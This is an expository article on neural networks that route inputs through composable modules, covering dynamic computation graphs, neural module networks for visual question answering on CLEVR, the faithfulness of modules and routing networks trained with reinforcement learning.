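# Neural networks that choose and compose modules at run time

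## Computation graphs, modules and routers

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Most networks are monolithic, meaning they apply all of their parameters in a fixed order to every input. A monolithic image classifier, for example, passes a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a road sign through the same stack of layers. Some models instead have a shared set of modules and a router. Each module is a function with its own parameters, usually a layer or a small network, and the router selects which module to apply next. The sequence of modules applied to an input is that input's path. Two inputs can take different paths, and a module can appear on a path several times or not at all.

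In 1991, before deep learning, Robert Jacobs and colleagues described networks that divided a task among sub-networks according to the input. The appeal of this approach has changed little since. If each module learned one reusable skill, a model could handle a new problem by combining skills it already had, much as a programmer calls existing functions. Trained modules often don't learn such skills, and much of the research has tried to find out why.

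### How gradients flow back along a graph

Training a network means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The adjustments are based on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. To compute the gradient, the software needs a computation graph, which records the operations it applied to the input and their order. The graph's nodes represent values and operations, its arrows show which values feed which operations, and the arrows never form a cycle. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) describes such graphs as the backbone of PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, the libraries most people use to write neural networks.

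*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) works through the function y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The program first computes ln 2 ≈ 0.693, 2 × 5 = 10 and sin 5 ≈ −0.959, and combines them into y ≈ 11.652. It then starts at y with a derivative of 1 and goes through the operations in reverse order, multiplying by each operation's derivative (the chain rule). The logarithm contributes 1/2 to ∂y/∂x₁ and the product contributes 5, so ∂y/∂x₁ = 5.5. The product contributes 2 to ∂y/∂x₂ and the sine contributes −cos 5 ≈ −0.284, so ∂y/∂x₂ ≈ 1.716.

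Backpropagation computes the derivatives of the loss with respect to every input and parameter in one backward pass, which is why it suits networks with billions of parameters and a single loss. The program has to keep intermediate values in memory until the backward pass reaches them, so memory use grows with the number of these values, as *A Brief Introduction to Automatic Differentiation for Machine Learning* (2021) explains.

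Backpropagation does not require a program to do the same thing for each input. A program with branches and loops still carries out a definite list of arithmetic operations when it runs, and the chain rule needs only that list. For this reason, Baydin and colleagues call the method blind to control flow. In a model with a router, gradients reach the parameters of whichever modules the router picked, with no extra work. But the choice itself is not recorded as arithmetic, so backpropagation does not show whether a different module would have done better.

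### Graphs recorded while the program runs

Early deep learning libraries generally required the user to declare the whole computation graph before running examples through it. Tokui, Okuta and colleagues (2019) call this scheme "Define-and-Run" and contrast it with the "Define-by-Run" scheme of their library, Chainer, which the Tokyo company Preferred Networks introduced in 2015. Each Chainer function stores a reference to its inputs when it runs, and these references, followed backward, make up the graph. Users can therefore control the graph's structure with ordinary Python conditions and loops. A graph that is built during the run and can differ from input to input is called a dynamic computation graph.

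A library that uses a static graph can optimise it in advance, schedule it across several devices, and spread the time spent building it over thousands of examples, as Neubig, Dyer and colleagues (2017) explain in *DyNet*. Their DyNet toolkit instead builds a new graph for every training example, so its designers had to make graph construction very fast. They note that libraries for automatic differentiation had worked this way since the 1980s. PyTorch made the approach common. Its main processor works through the branches and loops and sends the graphics chip (GPU) a plain sequence of operations, according to *PyTorch* (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019). The paper also reports that 296 submissions to the 2019 ICLR conference mentioned the library.

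GPUs are fast because they do the same operation on many inputs at once, so inputs with different graphs were still slow to process. *Deep Learning with Dynamic Computation Graphs* (Looks, Herreshoff and colleagues, 2017) found that a tree-shaped network ran more than 160 times faster fully batched than unbatched. The paper's method labels each operation with its depth in its own graph, then runs all operations of the same kind and depth together. On a GPU, with batches of 128 to 1,024 randomly shaped trees, this was at least 100 times faster than processing one tree at a time. When the trees all had the same shape, so that a programmer could batch them by hand, the method took up to 1.6 times as long as the hand-batched version.

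*On-the-fly Operation Batching in Dynamic Computation Graphs* (Neubig, Goldberg and Dyer, 2017) describes a scheduler that keeps a list of operations whose inputs are ready and groups similar ones. It uses a heuristic because finding the best possible grouping is NP-hard. It sped up a tree-shaped network 8.6-fold on a GPU, but a sentence parser only 2.7-fold. The parser chooses what to compute next from its own earlier predictions, so very few operations are available to group in advance. A router that reads the current state limits batching in the same way.

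Those figures are nearly ten years old, and the largest routed models built since then have mostly avoided the problem. In a mixture-of-experts language model, the router only picks among parallel modules inside each layer, according to the survey *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder, Vulić and Ponti, 2023). Every token (a word or piece of a word) still goes through the same sequence of layers, so the remaining engineering problem is spreading tokens evenly over the hardware.

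### The routing loop

The general case has no such fixed succession. Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation*, write it as a short loop. With x for the input, h for the current state and m for any side information such as a task label, it comes to this:

```
h ← x
repeat
    a ← router(h, m)
    if a = stop: return h
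    h ← module_a(h)
```

The state starts as the input. At each step, the router takes the state and either selects a module or stops. If it selects a module, that module's output becomes the state for the next step. In a neural network, the state is an activation, the vector of numbers that one layer passes to the next. During training, the program also saves each state and choice to score the router's decisions later.

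A few modules can be composed into many functions. For example, three modules might act on a single number: f₁(x) = 2x, f₂(x) = x + 3 and f₃(x) = x². If every path has exactly two steps, there are 3² = 9 paths. The table gives the function each path computes, with its value at x = 2 in brackets.

| First module | then f₁ | then f₂ | then f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 4x (8) | 2x + 3 (7) | 4x² (16) |
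| f₂ | 2x + 6 (10) | x + 6 (8) | (x + 3)² (25) |
| f₃ | 2x² (8) | x² + 3 (7) | x⁴ (16) |

Suppose f₁ doubles its input, f₂ adds 3 and f₃ squares. The order in which modules are applied matters, since from x = 2, f₁ then f₂ gives 7, while f₂ then f₁ gives 10. The nine two-step compositions are all different functions, but at x = 2 they produce only five different values, because doubling and squaring both give 4. A router trained only on x = 2 could therefore never learn whether to start with f₁ or f₃. Real training sets are larger, but several paths can still fit the data about equally well and give different results on other inputs.

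Designers often want paths of varying length. A "pass" action, which leaves the state unchanged, allows this within a fixed number of steps. With three modules and a pass action, two steps give 4² = 16 action sequences but only 13 distinct functions: the nine in the table, the three single modules (each reached by passing either first or last), and the identity function, reached by passing twice. A stop action gives the same 13 functions without the duplicates. The number of paths grows quickly in either case. Ten modules and six steps give a million paths with the parameters of only ten modules.

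Suppose the 2 in f₁ and the 3 in f₂ are trainable parameters, a and b. On the path f₁ then f₂, the output is ax + b, and its derivatives at x = 2 are 2 with respect to a and 1 with respect to b. On the path f₂ then f₁, the output is a(x + b), and the derivatives are 5 and 2. The same two modules get different gradients depending on their order, and f₃, which ran in neither case, gets none.

### Where designs differ

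The loop leaves open how the router turns its preferences into a choice. Say that it gives each module j a score αⱼ. Hard routing runs only the chosen modules. With a single choice per step the new state is

h′ = fₖ(h), where k is the module with the highest score.

Soft routing runs all the modules and takes a weighted sum:

h′ = Σⱼ αⱼ fⱼ(h), where the αⱼ are positive and add up to 1.

Top-k routing, a middle option between hard and soft routing, runs the k modules with the highest scores and divides those scores by their total so they again add up to 1. With the toy modules at x = 2, the outputs are 4, 5 and 4. If the scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, hard routing returns 4, soft routing returns 4.3 and top-2 routing returns 4.375.

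Under soft routing, the loss varies smoothly with the scores, so backpropagation can train the router along with everything else. But every module has to run on every input, and every update touches every module, which, as Ruder and colleagues remark, limits how modular the result can be. Hard routing runs and updates only the chosen modules. However, a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the choice, and therefore the loss, unchanged, so the router gets a zero gradient and has to be trained some other way.

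Designs also differ in what information the router uses. A router that uses only the original input can choose the whole path before any module runs. A router that uses the current activation can base later steps on the results of earlier modules, which is more flexible but harder to batch. A router that uses only a task label sends every example of a task down the same path. This makes batching easy and limits the number of paths in use to the number of tasks, but it requires labels, and the router cannot treat easy and hard examples of the same task differently.

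Routers also differ in whether they choose modules for each token, example or task. Mixture-of-experts language models route each token separately. Ruder and colleagues argue that the need to balance the load then stops the router from sending a whole passage to the module best suited to it, so several modules may have to learn the same thing. A model can instead route whole examples, for instance by averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence and scoring modules on the average. It can also route whole tasks by learning one vector per task. A router that sees only the task label cannot route tokens separately, because it cannot tell them apart.

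### Neighbouring ideas

Attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind current language models, also computes weights from the input. Those weights determine how much information flows from one position in a text to another, and the same functions then process that information. A router instead chooses which functions to apply. Some designs blur this distinction by using attention scores to decide which modules run.

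Architecture search automates network design by trying many candidates and keeping one, which then processes every input. A router continues to choose modules after training ends. Rosenbaum and colleagues treat routing as more general than architecture search and consider it most closely related to one-shot search, where the candidate designs share a single set of weights.

Early exit lets easy inputs leave a fixed stack of layers before the final layer. At each step of the loop, the router can either stop or run the one available module, so it controls only the length of the path.

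Hypernetworks, which generate the weights of another network, are the hardest to distinguish from networks that route between modules. Ruder and colleagues count them as a third kind of routing, beside hard and soft. That seems right when the generator is linear, because the generated weights are then a weighted sum of the columns of a matrix, and each column acts as a module's parameters. The comparison is weaker when the generator is a deeper network, because there is no longer a list of modules to inspect or reuse.

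### Transfer and interference

A network that runs every parameter on every input lets all its examples pull on the same numbers. Sometimes they pull the same way. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, turn this into a definition. Let gᵢ and gⱼ be the gradients of the loss on two examples. Then

transfer occurs when gᵢ · gⱼ > 0, and interference occurs when gᵢ · gⱼ < 0.

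*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives a first-order approximation of how training on one example changes the loss on another. A training step on example i moves the parameters by −ηgᵢ, where η is a small step size and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. The loss on example j then changes by about −η(gᵢ · gⱼ), so it goes up if the dot product is negative.

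The toy modules show how a training step on one example can affect another that uses the same path. Suppose the path f₁ then f₂ has output ax + b, with a = 2 and b = 3, and the loss is half the squared error. Example i has x = 2 and target 9, so its output is 7 and its gradient for (a, b) is (−4, −2). Example j has x = 1 and target 3, so its output is 5 and its gradient is (2, 2). The dot product of the gradients is −12. A step on i with η = 0.1 moves a to 2.4 and b to 3.2, which raises i's output to 8 and j's to 5.6. The step brings i closer to its target but increases j's loss from 2 to 3.38, a rise of 1.38 compared with the 1.2 given by the first-order approximation. If j's target were 6, the dot product would be +6 and the same step would reduce both losses.

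If j goes through f₃ instead, the two examples share no parameters. The dot product of their gradients is then exactly zero, so training on one neither helps nor harms the other. Riemer and colleagues stress this trade-off, since the sharing that makes interference possible is also the only source of transfer. A router determines which examples share which parameters. Soft routing separates examples less sharply, and Rosenbaum and colleagues argue that such mixtures only gate the sharing and still leave significant interference between tasks.

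Interference is easy to find in current models. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) studies models that learn both to interpret and to generate images. After the first phase of training, the two tasks' gradients mostly pointed against each other, with an average cosine similarity of −0.13. The change in loss predicted by the gradients' dot product correlated at 0.84 with the actual change, which is decent support for using the sign of the dot product to measure interference, at least over small steps. In two Llama language models, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) finds that gradients from different prompt templates conflict mainly in the early layers, with a gap of 23.4 percentage points in sign conflict between the first and last layers. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports that the interference term between tasks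 is much larger when a language model learns by imitating given answers than when it learns by reinforcement from rewards. These results show that interference exists and that its size depends on the layer and the training method, but they don't show that a router would fix it.

### The case for composing modules

Avoiding interference would justify separate modules. It would not justify chaining them. The argument for composition is more ambitious and rests on four premises:

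1. Different problems share subproblems.
2. Separate modules with a common interface can hold the solutions to those subproblems.
3. Training can find both the modules and the rule for choosing among them.
4. A model can then recombine the modules to solve problems that it never met in training.

Most people agree that problems share subproblems. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) gives several examples, including systems that read text in multiple scripts by first identifying the script and then calling a recogniser for it. But it is rarely obvious how to divide a problem. Ruder and colleagues note that a task usually has several reasonable decompositions, so the data alone may not determine which one a router should learn.

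The toy modules have a perfect common interface, since each takes a number and returns a number. Neural modules approximate this by keeping the state the same size throughout, but states of the same size can have different meanings. A module that has only ever received the output of one particular neighbour may do something useless with the output of another. Building modules in by hand might also be unnecessary if ordinary networks develop them unprompted. The evidence that Ruder and colleagues collect on this is mixed. Ordinary networks do form clusters of neurons that work together, but a 2021 study by Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that a given sub-network tends not to be reused for similar subtasks.

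Rosenbaum and colleagues observe that most earlier work either fixed the rule of composition and learned the modules, or fixed the modules and learned the rule. Learning both at once is harder because each depends on the other. The best choice of module depends on what the modules can do, which in turn depends on the inputs the router has sent them. At the start of training, the modules are random, so the router has no basis for choosing among them.

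The benefit of modules is being able to recombine them, which sometimes works. Ruder and colleagues give the example of Guaraní, a South American language that had no annotated data for dependency parsing, the task of marking which word in a sentence depends on which. Researchers could train one module for the language and another for the task, then combine them, even though neither had been trained on that pairing. This supports the idea that modules can be recombined, but a person chose the modules, so it doesn't show whether a learned router would have found the pair. If there are a million possible paths and training uses only a few hundred, both the router and the modules have to generalise.

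## Neural module networks, assembled from a question

At the start of training, a router has only random modules to choose from. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* by training only the modules and letting an ordinary grammatical parser decide which ones to run and how to connect them. They worked on visual question answering, in which a program answers a question about an image. "Where is the dog?" shares one part with "What color is the dog?" and another with "Where is the cat?", and a parser can identify those parts from the grammar.

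### From a sentence to a network

The parser identifies the dependencies between words. A short program keeps the relations around the question word, drops articles and auxiliary verbs, and reduces the remaining words to their base forms, so "What color is the truck?" becomes color(truck). Fixed rules then turn this expression into a layout, the tree of modules used to answer the question. Words at the leaves of the tree become `attend` modules, each of which searches the image for one thing. A word in the middle becomes a `re-attend` module if it has one branch below it and a `combine` module if it has two. The word at the top becomes a `measure` module for yes/no questions and a `classify` module for all others.

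Between the tips and the top, modules exchange attention maps. An attention map is a grid with one number for each region of the image, and the number is high where a module has found what it was looking for. This is the common interface that composition needs, since a `combine` module can take any two maps, wherever they came from. For the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?" the layout is

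```
measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))
```

The word in square brackets selects a set of parameters, so attend[red] and attend[circle] are different modules of the same type. In the 2015 design, attend[red] has its own weight vector, which it multiplies by the image features at each position. The re-attend[above] module takes an attention map as input, rather than the image, and passes it through two fully connected layers. The first layer reduces the map to 32 numbers.

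In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) rebuilt this set of modules and gave a formula for each. The table shows how their versions process the question. In the formulas, x is the image features, t is a vector representing the relevant words, a is an attention map, each W is a learned matrix, and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. A conv is a small learned filter that runs over every position.

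| 2015 module | 2017 module | Input | Output | Formula (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attend[red] | find | x, t for "red" | map of red things | conv₂(conv₁(x) ⊙ Wt) |
| attend[circle] | find | x, t for "circle" | map of circles | conv₂(conv₁(x) ⊙ Wt) |
| re-attend[above] | relocate | map of circles a, x, t for "above" | map of the area above circles | conv₂(conv₁(x) ⊙ W₁ sum(a ⊙ x) ⊙ W₂t) |
| combine[and] | and | two maps a₁, a₂ | map of their overlap | min(a₁, a₂) |
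| measure[is] | exist | one map a | scores for "yes" and "no" | Wᵀ vec(a) |

The term sum(a ⊙ x) adds up the image features, weighted by the map, to summarise what the attended region looks like. The vec operation flattens a map into a list and appends its largest and smallest values.

Suppose the image is a 3 × 3 grid with a red triangle at the top middle, a green circle in the centre and a red square at the bottom left, and suppose that every module does what its name suggests. The maps might look like this:

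```
red            circle         above circle   and
0   .9  0      0   0   0      0   .8  0      0   .8  0
0   0   0      0   .9  0      0   0   0      0   0   0
.8  0   0      0   0   0      0   0   0      0   0   0
```

The red square doesn't appear in the final map because the third map is zero at its position. The final map has a maximum of 0.8, and if `exist` has learned a large positive weight from that maximum to "yes", the answer is yes. Without the triangle, the final map would be all zeros and the answer would be no.

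Training uses only the image, the question and the correct answer. The gradient of the answer loss passes back through the modules the layout called. At the top-middle cell, the minimum passes the gradient only to its smaller input, 0.8, so the gradient from that cell reaches `relocate` and the `find` call for circles but not the `find` call for red things.

The module attend[red] is never directly trained to find red things. Andreas and colleagues call the labels a notational convenience, and a module labelled "cat" could in principle start out detecting couches. Reuse pushes it towards cats, because every layout whose question mentions a cat uses the same parameters, and few functions other than finding cats would help in all of them.

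The group tested the design on SHAPES, a small synthetic dataset with 15,616 images and 244 different yes/no questions about coloured shapes. The module network answered 90.6% correctly, compared with 65.3% for a recurrent network and 63.0% for always guessing the more common answer. On VQA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs with questions written by people, the module network alone scored 42.7%, below the 48.8% of a plain recurrent baseline. Combining its predictions with those of a recurrent network that read the whole question raised the score to 54.8%, which beat the published results of the time. The recurrent network helps partly because the parser drops useful information. For example, "What is flying?" and "What are flying?" both become what(fly), although one answer should be "kite" and the other "kites". The recurrent network can also learn that "brown" is a good guess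 for the colour of a bear, whatever the photograph shows.

### Choosing among candidate layouts

The parser also made obvious mistakes, such as turning "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" into be(people, likely). A wrong layout gives its modules misleading gradients, and a fixed parser cannot improve. *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016) kept the parser but let the model choose among several layouts built from the parser's output.

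Take "What cities are in Georgia?" The program collects the nouns, verbs and prepositional phrases attached to the question word or to "are", and turns each into a fragment of a layout. Here it gets one fragment that finds cities and another that finds things in Georgia. It then forms subsets of the fragments, joins the members of each subset with an `and` module, and puts either a describing or a measuring module on top. Two fragments have three non-empty subsets, so this question yields six candidates. A small network scores each candidate layout z:

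s(z) = aᵀσ(Bq + Cf(z) + d)

Here q is an encoding of the question, f(z) lists how many modules of each type the layout has and which words they use, σ sets negative numbers to zero, and a, B, C and d are parameters. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Scoring a layout takes little compute, but running the network it describes on an image takes much more, so the model samples one layout and runs only that network. Backpropagation trains the modules that ran. The scorer learns through REINFORCE, which makes well-rewarded choices more likely. The reward is the log-probability that the assembled network gave to the right answer, so training doesn't require anyone to supply the correct layout.

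The model improved modestly on the version with fixed layouts, reaching 59.4% on VQA against 58.7%. On GeoQA, a set of 263 questions about US geography, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 54.3%, and on a version that also asks whether things exist, it rose from 35.7% to 42.9%. The model searched very few layouts, all of them shallow trees with at most one conjunction, and the questions about photographs seldom needed anything more complex.

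### CLEVR

The CLEVR dataset introduced harder questions. It is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, wanted a test that a model could not pass by using such cues. They rendered 100,000 images of three to ten simple objects, which vary in shape, size, colour and material, and generated about a million questions from 90 families of templates. One of the easier questions asks for the size of a cylinder to the left of a brown metal object that is itself to the left of a big sphere. Within each family, they sampled questions so that the possible answers came up about equally often, which leaves a model little to gain from guessing.

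Every CLEVR question comes with a functional program, a list of the steps that answer it. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for multimodal models, gives the example of filtering for red, then moving to whatever is on the left, then counting. Researchers can use these programs to supervise a layout directly, or withhold them to test how a model does without that supervision. Johnson and colleagues tried the parser-based module network on CLEVR and found that its parsing rules failed on the longer questions. They also warned that a system hand-built with knowledge of CLEVR's simple world might do well there and fail everywhere else.

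### Layouts as sequences

The 2017 model of Hu and colleagues drops the parser at test time and generates the layout itself. A tree of modules can be written as a sequence in reverse Polish notation, in which the inputs of each module come before it. The layout for the red shape above a circle becomes

```
find  find  relocate  and  exist
```

Executing this requires only a stack. Each `find` puts a map on the stack, `relocate` takes off the latest map and puts back a shifted one, `and` takes off two and puts back one, and `exist` turns the last map into an answer. A recurrent network can now translate the question into a layout, emitting one module at a time, and the probability of the layout is the product of the probabilities of its modules. At each step the network also computes weights over the words of the question, and the weighted average of the word vectors becomes t. One `find`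 module can therefore look for red things, circles and everything else, whereas the 2015 design kept separate parameters for each word.

The group trained the model on CLEVR in three ways. In the first, it learned layouts and modules together from the answers alone. In the second, it learned to copy expert layouts, which the group derived from CLEVR's programs with handwritten rules, while the modules learned to answer using those layouts. The third started from the copied layouts and continued with REINFORCE but without the expert, so the model could depart from them. The table shows test-set accuracy in per cent, with two earlier models for comparison.

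| Model | All questions | "What size is…?" | Same size? | Same colour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network without modules | 68.5 | 87 | 52 | 55 |
| 2015 modules with expert layouts | 72.1 | 84.2 | 80.7 | 74.4 |
| 2017 model, from scratch | 69.0 | 88.1 | 50.1 | 53.9 |
| 2017 model, copied layouts | 78.9 | 90.5 | 89.4 | 52.5 |
| 2017 model, copied, then improved by reward | 83.7 | 93.1 | 92.6 | 82.8 |

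Trained from scratch, the module network is good at naming an object's size but no better than chance at deciding whether two objects are the same size, a difference the overall figures don't show. The attention network, which has no modules, has almost exactly the same profile, so being able to arrange modules freely helped little here. A comparison requires two branches that each find the right object and a module at the top that correctly combines their outputs. Until all of that works, a random layout with the right shape probably gets little more reward than one with the wrong shape, which leaves the network little to learn from.

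Copying expert layouts fixes the size comparisons immediately but leaves the colour comparisons at chance. The reward stage then raises accuracy on those from 52.5% to 82.8%, so the expert's layouts were not the best for these modules. In one example, the trained model inserted an extra `filter` before the comparison, which removed attention from empty parts of the scene and corrected the answer. REINFORCE seems to work well for repairing a nearly correct layout but poorly for finding one from scratch.

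### How many programs does it take?

CLEVR's expert layouts need no manual annotation, because the software that writes the questions also writes the programs. Questions that people ask would have to be annotated by hand. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, therefore measured how many annotated programs a model needs. Their program generator, also a recurrent network, maps a question to a sequence of functions. An execution engine then replaces each function with a module. All the modules share a generic design, a small block of convolutions that takes in a stack of 128 feature maps and returns another.

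Training had three stages. The generator first learned from a small set of annotated programs. The engine then learned to answer all the CLEVR questions, using the programs that the generator predicted. Finally, both trained together on answers alone, with REINFORCE for the generator. With all 700,000 annotated programs, the model reached 96.9%, above the 92.6% that human workers scored. With 18,000 it reached 95.4%, and with 9,000 it reached 88.6%. CLEVR contains about 450,000 distinct programs, so 18,000 cover at most 4% of them, and the generator cannot have memorised the rest.

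Other groups cut the number of annotated programs further. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) replaced the neural modules with ordinary Python functions that work on a list of the objects in the scene, which another network extracts from the image. With 270 annotated programs, three for each question family, plus reward from answers, it reached 99.8% accuracy. With 90 programs, accuracy fell to 74.4%. Because the functions were correct from the start, a correct program was rewarded immediately, and only the generator had to learn. But this design is very close to the hand-built system that CLEVR's makers had warned about. *Probabilistic Neural-symbolic Models for Interpretable Visual Question Answering* (Vedantam, Desai and colleagues, 2019) kept neural modules and treated the program as a hidden random variable to be inferred, which also reduced the number of annotated programs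 needed.

Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, used only 100 programs to train a model with learned modules. They report accuracy comparable to that of the 18,000-program model and of Vedantam's, which used 1,000. Their method borrows from a theory of how human languages become regular. They periodically replace the generator with a new one, which learns from a sample of its predecessor's programs and stops training early. Arbitrary patterns are hard to learn in a short time, so mostly the regular ones are passed on. They argue that without some such pressure, sensible layouts do not emerge when layouts and modules are learned together.

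The number of annotated programs can therefore shrink a great deal, but the first hundred or so seem to matter more than the next hundred thousand. A few examples are enough to establish what each function name should mean. The generator and the modules then have a shared starting point and can improve each other.

### What the gap between regimes means

The 2017 model's score drops from 83.7% to 69.0% without expert layouts, and there are at least two possible explanations. The answers may not contain enough information to determine a layout, or they may contain enough but the training method fails to extract it. On SHAPES, the same model scored 96.2% from scratch and 100% with expert layouts, so answers can be enough when the questions are simple.

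Stack-NMN, a later model by the same group, uses soft routing for the layout, so backpropagation can train the whole model (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018, *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*). At every step, each module reads and writes its own copy of the stack, and the model averages the resulting stacks with weights that depend on the question.

| Model | With expert layouts | Answers only |
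|---|---|---|
| 2017 end-to-end model | 83.7 | 69.0 |
| Johnson and colleagues' generator and engine | 96.9 | does not converge |
| Stack-NMN | 96.5 | 93.0 |

Stack-NMN also used a stronger image network, so comparing scores within a column doesn't isolate the effect of the design. The gap within each row is more informative, and it shrinks from 14.7 points to 3.5. Both models learned from the same kind of answers, so most of the 2017 gap looks like a failure of search. When trained without expert layouts, the soft model learned something close to discrete layouts. It put over 98% of the weight on one module on average, and accuracy fell only to 90.0% when it ran just the top module at each step.

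CLEVR turned out not to need layouts. *FiLM* (2017) presents a network with a fixed structure, in which the question adjusts the image features as they pass through, and reports 97.7% accuracy without program supervision. MAC, a recurrent attention model with no separate modules, reached 98.9%. After these results, accuracy on CLEVR was a weak argument for module networks. The remaining arguments were that they need less data, that they handle new combinations better (a later section covers the tests), and that a person can read the layout to see how the model reached its answer.

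### Do the modules do what their names say?

The last of these arguments assumes that modules do what their names suggest, for example that `find` locates objects. Early evidence was favourable but informal. Johnson and colleagues changed a single module in a program, such as from purple to blue, and saw the model's focus move to different objects. They concluded that the modules perform their intended functions. Yi and colleagues later reported that this model, when trained with 9,000 annotated programs, recovered only about half of the true programs. It tended to produce long, incorrect programs that happened to give the right answer.

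The 2017 end-to-end model showed a hint of this problem too. In one published example, a `find` module that should have located a red metallic thing also picked up the word "right". Hu and colleagues suggest that it searched only the left half of the image because a later module would look to the right. They present this as a strength, and it may well help accuracy, but the module's map then leaves out any red metallic things in the right half.

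Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured the problem. In their visual task, NLVR2, a model must decide whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. For "All the dogs are black", the correct program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and checks whether the two counts are equal. They gave the model the correct program, so any error had to come from the modules. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around what each module ought to select. They scored the modules with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if a module selects most of the right boxes and few wrong ones. An object detector proposed the candidate boxes and missed some objects, so the best achievable score was 0.89.

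The basic model answered 71.2% of the items correctly, close to the 71.7% of the monolithic network underneath it, but its modules scored 0.11 and did almost nothing that their names described. In one case, `find` returned meaningless probabilities for most boxes, and the `count` module above it still gave the correct number. The `count` module had access to the image features, so it didn't need the output of `find`.

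The group tried three changes. First, they swapped in a `count` module with fewer than 300 parameters and no access to the image features, so it had to rely on the maps it received. This raised the score to 0.28. Second, they pretrained `find` and `filter` on another dataset that labels the correct boxes. Third, they hid the rest of the sentence from each module, because in modern language encoders the vector for "car" in "red car" already carries some redness, which lets `find` do the filtering itself. All three together gave a score of 0.47 and an accuracy of 68.7%.

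On DROP, a set of questions about passages of text, supervision took little effort because simple heuristics extracted labels for the modules that find numbers and dates. Training with these labels lowered the unfaithfulness score from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly raised accuracy. The plain `find` module also improved, although the labels were not for it. Including a module that could answer directly from the passage raised accuracy by 2.7 points but made the other modules less faithful.

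The reply partly answers the objection. Intermediate supervision helps, and so does removing the shortcuts a module can use. But 0.47 is only about half of the possible 0.89, and someone has to know in advance what each module should output, which shifts some of the annotation burden from layouts to modules. More faithful modules generalised better on the text but not on the photographs.

Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, had reached a similar view of module design from their work on CLEVR. They kept the program generator of Johnson and colleagues but made the modules that locate objects pass on a single attention map instead of 128 feature maps, which leaves much less room to pass hidden information between modules. Their network scored 99.1% on CLEVR, so the restriction did not reduce accuracy there. However, they trained it on the correct programs, and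 CLEVR's clean rendered objects are much easier to locate than safety pins and rolls of toilet paper, two of the items on which Subramanian's modules did badly.

Readable steps can also mislead. In 2018 Hu and colleagues showed people the intermediate outputs of their models and asked them to rate the clarity of the reasoning from 1 to 4. Stack-NMN with expert layouts scored 3.47 and MAC scored 2.46. The researchers then asked people to predict from the same outputs whether the model's answer was correct, which it was in half the examples. People were right 54.5% of the time for Stack-NMN with expert layouts, which is within the margin of error of guessing, and 62.5% of the time for Stack-NMN without them. The group suspects that a model trained to imitate expert layouts can display a sensible-looking layout that doesn't reflect how it solves the problem.

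### Where the idea went

Large models pretrained on images and text took over visual question answering in general. Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Question Answering*, credit them with significant gains in accuracy. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) traces its approach back to neural module networks and gives their main weakness as the need for a supervised layout predictor, often trained on correct programs. In the successors it names, such as ViperGPT and VisProg, a language model writes the program instead. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) keeps the older division of labour. One neural network turns the image into a description of the scene, another turns the question into a functional program, and a logic solver derives the answer from a fixed set of rules.

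## Routing networks, which learn the modules and the router together

Module networks that answer questions about images relied on a parser or expert layouts, and usually did much worse without them. Rosenbaum, Klinger and Riemer (2017) used neither in *Routing Networks*. Their modules have no names or prescribed jobs, and the router gets no examples of correct paths. They worked on multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks at once. They hoped that related tasks would share modules and conflicting tasks would use different ones. The only extra information the model receives is a task label.

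### States, actions and rewards

At each decision, the router's state consists of the current representation of the input, the task label, and the depth, which is the number of decisions it has already made. Its actions are the available modules plus "pass". The depth has a maximum, so every path ends. The router receives a reward of +1 if the model's final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

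Suppose the input is a photograph of a beaver and the task is to name an aquatic mammal. The router might pick module 4, then pass, then pick module 11, so the prediction comes from f₁₁(f₄(h)), where h is the representation that reaches the router. If the prediction is "otter", backpropagation adjusts modules 11 and 4 to reduce the classification loss, and a reinforcement learning rule uses the reward of −1 to make the router's three choices less likely for this task.

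The loss gives every parameter on the path a direction to move in, but the reward is one number for the whole path and doesn't show which choice was at fault. The negative of the loss would be a more informative reward than a plain ±1. However, Rosenbaum (2020), in *Dynamic Composition of Functions for Modular Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends the 2017 work, found that ±1 worked clearly better and suspected that a few examples with very large losses were distorting the loss-based reward.

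### Paying the router to share

The design has an optional second reward, which encourages tasks to use the same modules. For each chosen module a, the router receives

r(a) = (ρ / n) · C(a)

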